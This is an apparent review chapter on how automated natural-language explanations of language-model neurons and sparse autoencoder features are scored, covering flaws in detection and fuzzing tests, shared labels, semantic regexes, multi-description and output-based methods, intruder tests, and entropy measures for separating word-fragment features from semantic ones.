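The problem was known soon after automated explanations became common. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers sampled 300 descriptions from the top 0.6%, all with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To test whether each neuron fired on words that fit its description, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing such words. They also searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered them.

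Even these top descriptions had a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Their F1 scores correlated at −0.1 with GPT-4's original scores, so within this group a higher score did not indicate a better description. These figures are for neurons in an old model and may not hold for dictionary features.

Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with an imaginary neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common among the test cases, half of the description's predictions are wrong. The original score used five passages with strong activations and five random ones, however. If n per cent of passages contain "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is

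$$1-(1-n/100)^5 \approx 5n/100$$

For a rare string this is close to zero, and the description is very likely to get a perfect score. The same argument applies to a slightly too broad description of feature 36, with tokens that end in "o" in place of "2001".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as their descriptions suggest. High precision would not have settled this, since a neuron can respond to a concept without the model using that response. For a neuron supposedly about years, they could give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year, and see whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied.

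Measuring precision properly takes more computation than measuring recall. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls it extremely expensive when GPT-4 has to simulate the activations. In the invented example, only one token in 500 is active in a random sample, so the scorer would have to process a huge amount of text to find enough active tokens.

Programs make a description easier to test when it refers to fixed strings. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned the descriptions of some features into regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. About half of the descriptions matched their features with F1 scores of at least 99.5%. The rest were too broad to varying degrees. The paper also describes a limit that no scoring formula can remove. If a feature fires on "Tom" only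 after "Hello", and the data never contain "Tom" anywhere else, the description "Tom" will pass every test on those data.

The obvious remedy is to test explanations against better counterexamples. Ma and colleagues look for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, and find that these expose biases in existing methods. For a spelling feature, however, counterexamples need to be similar in spelling rather than meaning. A sentence on the same topic is hardly better than a random one for testing the explanation "tokens ending in u". The useful counterexamples are tokens that end in "o" and tokens that contain a "u" but don't end in one.

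A good fuzzing score may depend on how the pipeline prepares its examples. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The activating examples were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. The correct marks therefore nearly always included the middle token, while the marks in the negative examples almost never did. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the descriptions, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read them.

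The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code. If the negative marks were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, only slightly above the language models. There is no sign that the models used this shortcut, but only 16 examples per scorer could have revealed it. The rule's result still means that a score of 0.838 is not by itself evidence that the description was informative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines stay competitive with trained dictionaries on four standard measures, which raises a related doubt about the dictionaries.

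A simple control is to give the scorer a description of another feature. Chen did this in a simulation test on ordinary text, cut at random places so that the scorer could not use position as a clue. Over 49 features, a commercial decision model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the right descriptions contained information about their features. The control would be especially useful for labels such as "parts of words", because swapping them would probably have little effect on the score.

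### One description for many features

McCann calls this problem descriptive collision. Several features share a description that may be true of each but doesn't distinguish them. The 722 features in the reanalysed collection had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone appeared on 101 features across 18 layers and four types of model component.

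To express how much a label reveals about a feature's identity, McCann uses mutual information. If N is the number of features and n_a the number that have label a, the labels provide

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits of information. With 722 features, identifying one exactly would take 9.50 bits. The labels supply 6.65, or 70%, and the missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features. "Plural nouns" accounts for roughly a third of this loss.

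These numbers probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. The most common labels in the collection nearly all concern singular and plural forms or gender, so its features are more alike than a random sample would be. Features in different layers that share a label may also cause little confusion, because researchers know which layer each feature comes from. The notes some experts added are better evidence that the labels left something out. For the "plural nouns" features, experts mentioned algebra in one note, scientific and coding contexts in another, and the prediction of particular words such as "are" in others.

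Detection can't reveal a collision because it compares the predictions from a description with only one feature's activations, without testing whether the same description would do equally well for a different feature. McCann proves this for the simplest case, in which two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same test passages, so they must receive the same score.

The proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, compares a feature with its neighbours, the features that fire on similar text. A judge reads the description and two passages, one that activates only the target feature and one that activates only a neighbour. The judge should rate the first passage as the better match. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, this would take about 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann has not yet tested it on machine-written labels.

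This test would suit fragment features well. If the target fires on tokens that end in "u" and its neighbour on tokens that end in "o", a judge given the description "short substrings" has no reason to prefer either passage, and the score should be close to 0.5. "Tokens ending in u" should bring it close to 1, as long as the judge can see where the tokens end. The machine labels for neurons 1380 and 2279 in GPT-2 small would probably fail this test if the two neurons were paired as target and neighbour.

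### Features that miss similar text

Low precision can mean that the description is too broad, or that the feature skips some of the text that a reasonable description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity. In their audit, Parkhamchuk and Payne also use "absorption" for explanations that are too broad or too narrow, which is a problem with the explanation and not necessarily with the feature.

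To separate the two, Tian and colleagues measure sensitivity without using a description. They collect 15 short excerpts that activate a feature and have GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts with the same properties. Sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate the feature. In an early trial, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

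They applied the method to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about one million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 fired often enough and still responded to shortened excerpts. Most of these had good sensitivity. Among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Poor sensitivity affected about 6% of the features that looked interpretable, although Parkhamchuk and Payne state in their summary of this work that it affected the majority. The share could differ among the features that the filter removed.

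Human raters checked whether the new texts were poor matches for the features' real examples. Without knowing which texts were which, they rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Average sensitivity also declined as dictionaries became larger, so a larger dictionary may contain more features that look clean in their examples but fire on only part of the text that their labels suggest.

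When this method is used on fragment features, a new text may contain the right letters in the wrong tokens, and human raters are unlikely to notice. To activate a feature for tokens that end in "u" in the middle of a word, GPT-4.1-mini would have to choose words that Gemma's tokeniser cuts after a "u", but nothing in the text shows where those cuts are. A low score could then mean either that the feature is unreliable or that the generated text never contained the right token.

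A language model that generates test text from a description can also fail by writing about a character pattern instead of including it. For a feature that fires on curly braces, it may write a sentence about the use of braces in programming that contains no braces. The feature then stays inactive, which lowers the description's score even though the description is correct.

Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-3.5. More than 95% of its test sentences were valid, but most of the mistakes involved descriptions of form, such as spelling. They therefore used regular expressions to decide whether a string fit such a description. For fragment features, the program should check the tokens from the studied model's own tokeniser, because searching the raw text for the letter "u" would also find it where no token ends.

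## Tests of other ways to describe a feature

Besides short English phrases, researchers have tried a pattern language, several descriptions per feature, and descriptions of the tokens a feature promotes. Others have dropped the description and tested whether people can recognise a feature's pattern from examples.

Two familiar cases show how well these alternatives suit fragment features. The first follows a spelling rule, "tokens ending in u". The second is neuron 1380 in GPT-2 small, whose triggers include "bellig", "break" and "across" and share no known rule. The studies don't report results for either case, so the descriptions given here are inferences from each method's rules and prompts.

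### Semantic regexes

A program can run a regular expression, or regex, exactly as written, but an ordinary regex matches characters, not meanings. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) propose a language that keeps the compact notation of regexes and adds ways to refer to meaning. They surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added an element whenever they found a recurring pattern that the language couldn't yet express well.

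| Element | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Grammatical forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Words in the same area of meaning, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
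| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | A time followed by "p.m." |
| Alternation | Two patterns with a vertical bar between them | Either pattern |
| Quantifier | `[:field color:]?` | A colour or nothing |

With these elements, the explainer has to specify whether a feature depends on form or meaning. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B both fire on the token "Advertisement". Their English descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", and the second could cover any sign of advertising. Both features had the same semantic regex, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`.

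For the main test, GPT-4o-mini described 100 features per layer in three dictionaries, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2-2B. It wrote a semantic regex for each feature and two English descriptions, using one prompt based on EleutherAI's method and another based on OpenAI's. The same model then scored all three. These are the average scores for GPT-2, together with the results for length and consistency:

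| Measure | Semantic regex | English, EleutherAI prompt | English, OpenAI prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Purity | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Median length, all three dictionaries | 41 characters | 139 characters | 55 characters |
| Identical descriptions in repeated runs | 33.6% | 0% | 12.2% |

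Clarity measures whether text written from the description activates the feature. Purity measures how well a judge given the description can separate active passages from inactive ones. Faithfulness measures whether the description fits the text the model generates when researchers amplify the feature.

The results of Boggust and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that semantic regexes are as accurate as English. They count two methods as equal if one is at most 5% worse than the other. By this standard, the regexes matched English on clarity in all three dictionaries, but on detection only for GPT-2. The regexes did better than the OpenAI prompt on several measures and worse than the EleutherAI prompt on most. They had the lowest purity of the three methods in every dictionary, even though the notation is intended to be precise. When the researchers repeated the GPT-2 test on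 a smaller sample with a stronger model, GPT-4o, the gaps to the EleutherAI prompt on detection and purity hardly changed.

Part of the gap may come from the scorer, which had to learn the notation from a short explanation and a few examples. Boggust and colleagues saw it misread some elements. A program could avoid such mistakes when a description contains only symbols, but fields and contexts still require judgement.

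The regexes are clearly shorter than the English descriptions. One English description begins "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", while the regex for the same feature is `[:symbol 54:]`.

To test consistency, the researchers had each method describe the same features five times, each from a different sample of activating text. They argue that identical descriptions make redundant features easier to find. However, a short description in a restricted language is more likely to come out the same twice, even if it is wrong. Two features with slightly different behaviour may also get the same regex, which is the collision problem McCann measured in expert labels.

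The user study involved 24 AI practitioners from the researchers' own organisation and 12 GPT-2 features. Each participant read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the near miss's activation. Participants scored at least as well with semantic regexes on nine of the 12 features.

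The English descriptions sometimes misled participants with extra detail. One feature fires on "expected to" and its variants, but its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation. So one participant offered a sentence about the meaning of the phrase "expected to" as a near miss, and the feature fired strongly. By contrast, `[:field days of the week:]` was too brief for a feature that responds to weekdays in full sentences. Many participants wrote only "Monday", which activated it only slightly.

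The researchers chose features for which both descriptions were already accurate. The study therefore shows how well people can use an accurate description in each format, but not which format is more likely to give an accurate description of a difficult feature.

### A spelling rule in a language of exact strings

A symbol can be a piece of a word, so a semantic regex for neuron 1380 could simply list its triggers:

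`[:symbol bellig:]|[:symbol break:]|[:symbol across:]`

The regex takes 52 characters, compared with 21 for the plain list "bellig, break, across". Both are easy to test, but neither predicts any other triggers.

The spelling rule is harder. In an ordinary regex, `u$` matches any string that ends in "u", because the dollar sign marks the end. Semantic regexes have no such sign, no wildcard for "any characters", and no element for the start or middle of a word. If the explainer used only exact strings, the description would begin like this:

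`[:symbol Su:]|[:symbol Gu:]|[:symbol Lu:]|[:symbol Hu:]|`

A list of a few hundred tokens would be several thousand characters long. It would also be incomplete, because the explainer reads only ten passages per feature and most of the tokens wouldn't appear in them.

The explainer could also write `[:field token ending in u:]`. A field is defined as covering variants in meaning, but Boggust and colleagues also use one for a rule about form. An example in their scoring prompts describes "of" before a capitalised word as `[:symbol of:] [:field Capitalized Word:]`. A field like this is short and can be correct, but it is an English description inside brackets. The explainer still has to identify the final "u", which it failed to do for feature 36.

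Spelling rules written as fields could also distort comparisons between layers. Boggust and colleagues generated regexes for 1,000 features per layer and found that fields become more common in later layers while lexemes become rarer. They take this as a sign that later features are more abstract. The conclusion fits other research, but a count of fields includes any spelling rule that the explainer wrote as a field.

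For features with many unrelated triggers, Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that the regexes are often incoherent. They give this example:

`@{:context syntax:}([:symbol by:]|[:symbol (:]|[:symbol last:]|[:symbol then:]|...|[:symbol ->:])`

The list may be accurate, but the context "syntax" hardly narrows it down. An English explanation of the same feature might have been "common words and symbols in code", which is easier to read but possibly less accurate. If no rule exists, the incoherent regex at least makes that visible.

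### Several descriptions for one feature

Another option is to give a feature several descriptions. Ma and colleagues use a structured format with separate components, and an explainer that searches a tree of candidate explanations and refines them step by step. They report that both changes improve the explanations. Such a format should suit a feature like neuron 1380, provided a component can name a string instead of a topic.

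An earlier alternative, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote and colleagues, 2023), turns the token sequences that activate a neuron into a graph. A graph can show context as well as the active token, but for a feature with hundreds of triggers it would be as unwieldy as a long alternation.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, describe a method that always writes five descriptions per feature:

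1. It collects 1,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens from the top 1% by average activation.
2. It turns each text into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and sorts the vectors into five clusters.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 texts with the highest activation in each cluster, with the active tokens marked, and writes one description per cluster.

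The average similarity between the five descriptions then serves as a measure of polysemanticity. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning received descriptions that included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

To score a description, Gemini wrote ten texts that fit it, and the researchers compared the feature's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 control texts. The score is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. They tested about 60 features or neurons per model:

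| Units tested | Best of five descriptions | Average of the five | Earlier method with one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The comparison in the first row overstates the new method's advantage, because the best of five descriptions has an edge over a single one even if all five are guesses. In a control experiment, the researchers paired GPT-2 XL neurons with descriptions of other neurons. The average score fell to 0.52, almost chance, but the best of five still scored 0.65. Real descriptions therefore add about 0.20, not 0.35. A typical description from the set is no better than the single one from OpenAI's earlier method.

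On SAE features, the method barely beat chance. Kopf and colleagues see this as further evidence that dictionaries may not make models easier to interpret. Their scoring could also explain the result. It averages a feature's activation over a long text, so a feature that fires on one token out of 512 gets a very low average. SAE features are also often exactly zero, and the published formula counts a tie between two texts as a failure, which could push a score below 0.5.

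For the "u" feature, this method would probably do more harm than good. It clusters passages by their overall meaning, so texts about Gucci, Huawei and French cuisine would probably end up in different clusters. It then prompts Gemini to look for "overarching concepts" without listing or quoting the marked words. Gemini would probably return five topics, such as fashion, phones and food. These topics would not be very similar, so the feature would count as highly polysemantic even though it follows one rule.

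Neuron 1380 has a different problem because "break" and "across" occur in texts on every subject, so clustering by topic would scatter each word over several clusters. Even if Gemini identified the words, its instructions would stop it from naming them. For fragment features, it would be better to cluster by the active token and its neighbours than by the whole passage, and to use a prompt that allows quoted strings.

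### Descriptions of the output

A feature's effect on the next token may follow a rule even if the text that activates the feature seems arbitrary. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to describe this effect automatically.

The first, vocabulary projection, uses the same kind of list that Neuronpedia shows. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 tokens that a feature promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. The second, token change, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, then records which tokens' scores change most on average. Because this method runs the model, the changes include the feature's effects through later layers.

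Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the feed-forward features of Gemma-2 2B, vocabulary projection takes about 140 times less computation than running the model on 25,000 short sequences to find activations, and token change takes about 400 times less.

They scored each description with two tests:

- In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group produced a higher average activation. If the feature stayed silent on all ten sentences, the description failed, so a useless description can score far below 50%.
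- In the output test, a judge read three sets of generated text, one produced while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying random others. The judge had to choose the set that matched the description, so chance is about 33%.

The results below are for dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small's hidden states and on the feed-forward outputs of Llama-3.1 8B.

| Evidence given to the explainer | GPT-2, input | GPT-2, output | Llama, input | Llama, output |
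|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 44.4% | 44.1% | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Vocabulary projection | 23.7% | 42.8% | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Token change | 25.4% | 43.4% | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All three | 60.4% | 47.2% | 62.7% | 51.6% |

On their own, the output methods were poor at predicting what activates a feature. Their advantage on the output test varied between dictionaries. Vocabulary projection scored 56.5% on Gemma-2's hidden states, compared with 49.2% for activating text, but had no advantage on GPT-2.

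Adding the output evidence raised GPT-2's score on the input test by 16 percentage points, although that test doesn't measure the feature's effect on output. The promoted and suppressed tokens therefore seem to help the explainer understand the activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions may also raise the score by giving the sentence writer more chances to include at least one activating token.

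The researchers compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma Scope features. In 41% of cases, the two were similar. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23%, each described a different part of the feature's role. For example, one feature fires on text about competition in business and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

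For fragment features, the output is most useful in two situations:

- **The fragments share a next letter or a next piece**, as with feature 8637 in Gemma-2-2B, which promotes tokens that begin with "e".
- **The promoted tokens complete the fragments**, as "pport" and "cci" do for feature 20251 in GPT-2 small. These completions also show where the tokeniser cut the word.

For neuron 1380, a pattern in the promoted tokens would be the first good evidence of a rule.

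An automated explainer could easily miss both kinds of pattern. For vocabulary projection, it is told to find a "cohesive theme or concept" and warned that the list may contain noise, including unrelated terms and symbols. An explainer following these instructions might discard "pport" and "cci" and base its theme on the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as those that respond to position.

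They also found that vocabulary projection works less well in early layers, where detokenisation happens and many fragment features are likely to be. Feature 20251 is in layer 2 of GPT-2 small, so its clear list of completions may be an exception. Token change might work better in early layers, but a feature that helps attention find the other half of a word may have no consistent effect on the next token.

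The explainer also receives the tokens a feature promotes and those it suppresses, but its description does not have to say which are which. This matters for neurons like the "school" neuron that Voita and colleagues found, which suppresses the word that activates it. A description that mentions "school" would correctly identify the neuron's input but mislead readers about its effect on the output.

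Output evidence can also help when no activating text is available. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2 features that Neuronpedia classed as "dead" because they had never fired in its data. They activated 62% of those trained on hidden states and 9% of those trained on feed-forward outputs, using prompts built from the output descriptions and tokens. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was just the start-of-text marker followed by a single token. A feature that fires only on a rare fragment could easily look dead in a small text sample, so this method may find fragment features that a search of ordinary text would miss.

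### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

A description can succeed only if the feature has a recognisable pattern and someone has put that pattern into words. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose try to test only for the pattern. They call a feature interpretable if people can tell active examples from inactive ones, whether or not they can explain how.

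In their intruder test, an evaluator sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four have their active tokens marked. The intruder activates other features and has random tokens marked. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. All four active passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the researchers can score strong and weak activations separately.

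Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. Their accuracy was 64% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83 but were usually lower.

Human scores on the intruder test agreed much more closely with fuzzing (0.77) than with detection (0.48). This is plausible because the intruder test and fuzzing both mark the active tokens, while detection doesn't.

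A faster version replaces the language model with a small embedding model and checks whether active passages lie closer to each other than to inactive ones. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.78 after the researchers trained the embedding model on marked examples, and at 0.42 without this training. They suspect that ordinary embedding models don't capture what the marks mean, which is another reason to doubt that clusters based on such models can separate features by spelling.

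The "u" feature could do well on this test. If the marks surround "Gu", "Lu", "cu" and "Hu" in four passages and "market" in the fifth, most people would pick the fifth even if they couldn't state the rule. But they could also pick it just by noticing that the other four are pieces of words, so a high score wouldn't show that anyone had noticed the "u". As in detection, the test would need closer counterexamples, such as a passage with "Go" marked.

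For neuron 1380, the result would depend on how many tokens trigger it. If it fired on only three, at least two of the four active passages would share a token, and an evaluator who noticed this could narrow the choice to three passages or fewer. If it fired on hundreds of unrelated tokens, the score should be close to 20%. That would be a fair result for a feature with no visible pattern, but a feature with a hidden rule, such as one that fires on base64 strings that encode text, might score just as badly.

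In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the same feature, four at one strength and one at another. When four activated the feature strongly and one very weakly, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. Passages that activate a feature strongly can therefore look quite different from those that activate it weakly.

### How the alternatives compare

The accuracy scores can't be compared directly across studies because each study used its own test. One exception is the experiment with five descriptions per feature, which also tested the combined descriptions from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. On Gemma Scope features, the combined descriptions scored 0.58 and the best of the five scored 0.54, but with 60 features the difference is well within the margin of error.

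The studies also differ in how thoroughly they involved people:

| Method | Length | Test with people | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | Median of 41 characters | 24 practitioners wrote phrases for 12 features | A spelling rule, inside a long list or a "field" |
| Five descriptions | Five short phrases | One of the researchers labelled the clusters of six features | A single spelling rule, behind several topics |
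| Output description | One sentence, or two with the input | Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 features | What activates the feature |
| Intruder test | No description | The two researchers judged 105 features | The pattern itself |

Graduate students rated descriptions based on activating text higher on input and those based on the vocabulary higher on output, and they rated the combination highest on both. These ratings broadly agree with the automated tests. Only the semantic regex study tested readability by measuring whether people could use a description to predict a feature's behaviour.

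For "tokens ending in u", the best description is still the English phrase, ideally with a regex that a program can run on the tokens. Output evidence can help an explainer find the rule, and an intruder test with similar spellings can show whether people recognise it. For "bellig, break, across", a plain list is more accurate than a theme, and it should come with the share of the neuron's activation that the listed tokens account for. These descriptions don't require a new language, but the prompts must allow an explainer to describe spelling and quote fragments.

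## Measurements that separate lexical from semantic features

Judging features one at a time is slow, even with written descriptions. A program can instead compute a number for every feature in a dictionary from recorded activations or the model's weights. Such numbers can narrow a search for fragment features, but nobody designed the existing ones for this purpose, and each misclassifies some fragment features.

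### How many tokens activate the feature

Token-distribution entropy measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. To compute it, researchers collect passages in which the feature fires and add up its activation on each distinct token. Dividing each sum by the total gives every token t a share p_t, and the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

If the activation is spread evenly over n tokens, the entropy is log₂ n. The features below are invented.

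| Feature fires evenly on | Entropy |
|---|---|
| The single token "lat" | 0 bits |
| Four forms of "school", with and without a capital and a leading space | 2 bits |
| 32 word pieces that end in "u" | 5 bits |
| 32 colour words | 5 bits |

Entropy picks out the "lat" feature, but it gives the word pieces and the colour words the same value because the formula uses only the shares. It also ignores context. EleutherAI's feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't" has an entropy of 0 bits, and so would a feature that fires on "stop" everywhere. The token concentration that Parkhamchuk and Payne used has the same limits because it is the largest share.

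Token entropy also depends on which passages are used. Neuron 111 fires on many kinds of text, but in 16 of its top 20 examples it fired on the same word piece. Even if the other four tokens were all different and all 20 activations were equally strong, the entropy would be only 1.1 bits.

### Entropy in trained and random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used entropy to find a difference that explanation scores did not show. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on altered versions of those models. Most of the altered versions had random weights, so they had learned nothing about how words combine into sentences.

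| Version of the model | Fuzzing score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises with depth |
| All weights replaced by noise with the same mean and variance | Often similar to trained | Low, with no rise |
| The same, but with the trained embeddings kept | Often similar to trained | Low, with no rise |
| Weights from before training began | Often similar to trained | Low, with no rise |
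| Control: trained weights, but a new random embedding each time a token appears | Near chance | High at every depth |

The dictionaries kept the 32 strongest features per token and were trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen features from each dictionary, then used them in the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Dictionaries trained on ten times as much text gave similar results.

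Heap and colleagues also published two randomly chosen features for every fourth layer of the largest model. In the trained version, the entropy of these features averages 0.09 in layers 0 to 8 and 0.47 in layers 12 to 28. In the random version with trained embeddings, the averages are 0.20 and 0.06. These values seem to be on a scale from 0 to 1 rather than in bits. The sample is small, at sixteen features per version, but it follows the same pattern as the full results.

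In the random versions, features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanation scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some features fired on many different tokens and still had a good explanation. Such features are natural candidates for semantic features, but some of them are fragment features. One fragment feature from layer 20 has an entropy of 0.64 and a fuzzing score of 0.90. It is labeled "Initial or partial segments of personal names, specifically surnames" and fires on pieces of names such as "Dunham" and "Jolie".

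Heap and colleagues describe entropy as a preliminary, indirect measure of how abstract a feature is. They claim only that average explanation scores can fail to distinguish dictionaries for trained models from those for random ones, not that the trained models' dictionaries contain nothing more.

### Why a random model still has neat token features

The weights of a random model are arbitrary but fixed. A token therefore starts with the same vector every time it appears, and each layer applies the same transformation to it.

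A simplified case shows why this is enough for a dictionary. Suppose an activation vector **x** is a sum of a few active features, **x** = D**z**, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of **z** are zero. A layer that multiplies **x** by any fixed matrix W produces

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The feature directions change from D to WD, but **z** stays the same, so the same features are active on the same tokens. Training a dictionary on the output can recover the features in their new directions.

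Real layers aren't purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network. The data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. The dictionaries could still reconstruct the network's output from few active features. The dictionaries did almost as well when the input was plain noise, which suggests that a random network can also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

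Explanation scores depended heavily on consistent embeddings. In the control version, where a token's vector changed each time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance even though all the other weights were trained.

A random model treats a word piece like any other token, so its dictionary can contain fragment features too. One feature in the last layer studied fires on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Its label, "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", doesn't identify this fragment. The table shows four more features from the largest model.

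| Model and layer | What the examples share | Entropy | Fuzzing score | Label, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, layer 0 | "Kre" in "Kreiger" and "Kregen" | 0.009 | 0.96 | Words starting with "Re", often for repetition or return |
| Random with trained embeddings, layer 12 | "unted" in "haunted" and "headhunted" | 0.025 | 0.93 | The token "ol" as part of various words |
| Fully random, layer 8 | "IFT" in "GIFT", "DRIFT" and "NIFTY" | 0.060 | 0.77 | Quantities, measurements or percentages |
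| Fully random, layer 24 | "vegetables" | 0.000 | 0.96 | The word "vegetables" |

All four features have low entropy, so entropy doesn't separate the three word pieces from the whole word. The fuzzing scores don't separate the bad labels from the good ones either. The label about "Re" gives a meaning to a piece of several surnames, and it scores as well as the correct label for "vegetables".

A feature that fires on many tokens with a shared spelling pattern, such as dozens ending in "u", is evidence that the model learned something about spelling, whereas a feature for a single fragment is not. In a fully random model, the embeddings of "Su" and "Gu" are unrelated, so nothing would lead a dictionary to group them by spelling. Some of the dictionary's features do combine several tokens, but the combinations look arbitrary. For example, one label lists "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog".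 A consistent spelling pattern points to learning in the embeddings but not necessarily in later layers, which could pass the information on without using it.

### What the promoted tokens have in common

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, classify features without running the model on text. They use the weights to calculate the ten tokens that each feature promotes most, as on Neuronpedia. A feature counts as semantic if it passes three tests.

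The first is edit similarity. The edit distance d between two tokens is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. For k tokens, the average similarity is

$$L = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{d(t_i,t_j)}{\max(|t_i|,|t_j|)}\right)$$

where |t| is the length of a token. The second test uses the average cosine similarity between the tokens' embeddings:

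$$C = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_j\rVert}$$

The third is again an entropy, but over the 100 most promoted tokens instead of the tokens that activate the feature:

$$E = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i\ln p_i, \qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{100}\exp(s_j)}$$

Here s_i is the score the feature gives to token i. Both similarities must be above their cutoffs, and the entropy must be below its cutoff. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

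Averaged over all layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B passed. These figures depend heavily on the cutoffs. About half of the features pass with cutoffs at the 25th percentile, and about 10% pass with cutoffs at the 75th. The pass rate therefore doesn't measure how common semantic features are.

The pattern across layers is more stable. In Gemma, the pass rate is high at the start, falls in the middle and rises again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it starts near zero and exceeds 50% in the last layer. A second version of the test uses the tokens that match the feature's encoder direction and so are likely to activate it. In Llama, this version gives the opposite trend, with many early features passing but almost none after the first third of the model.

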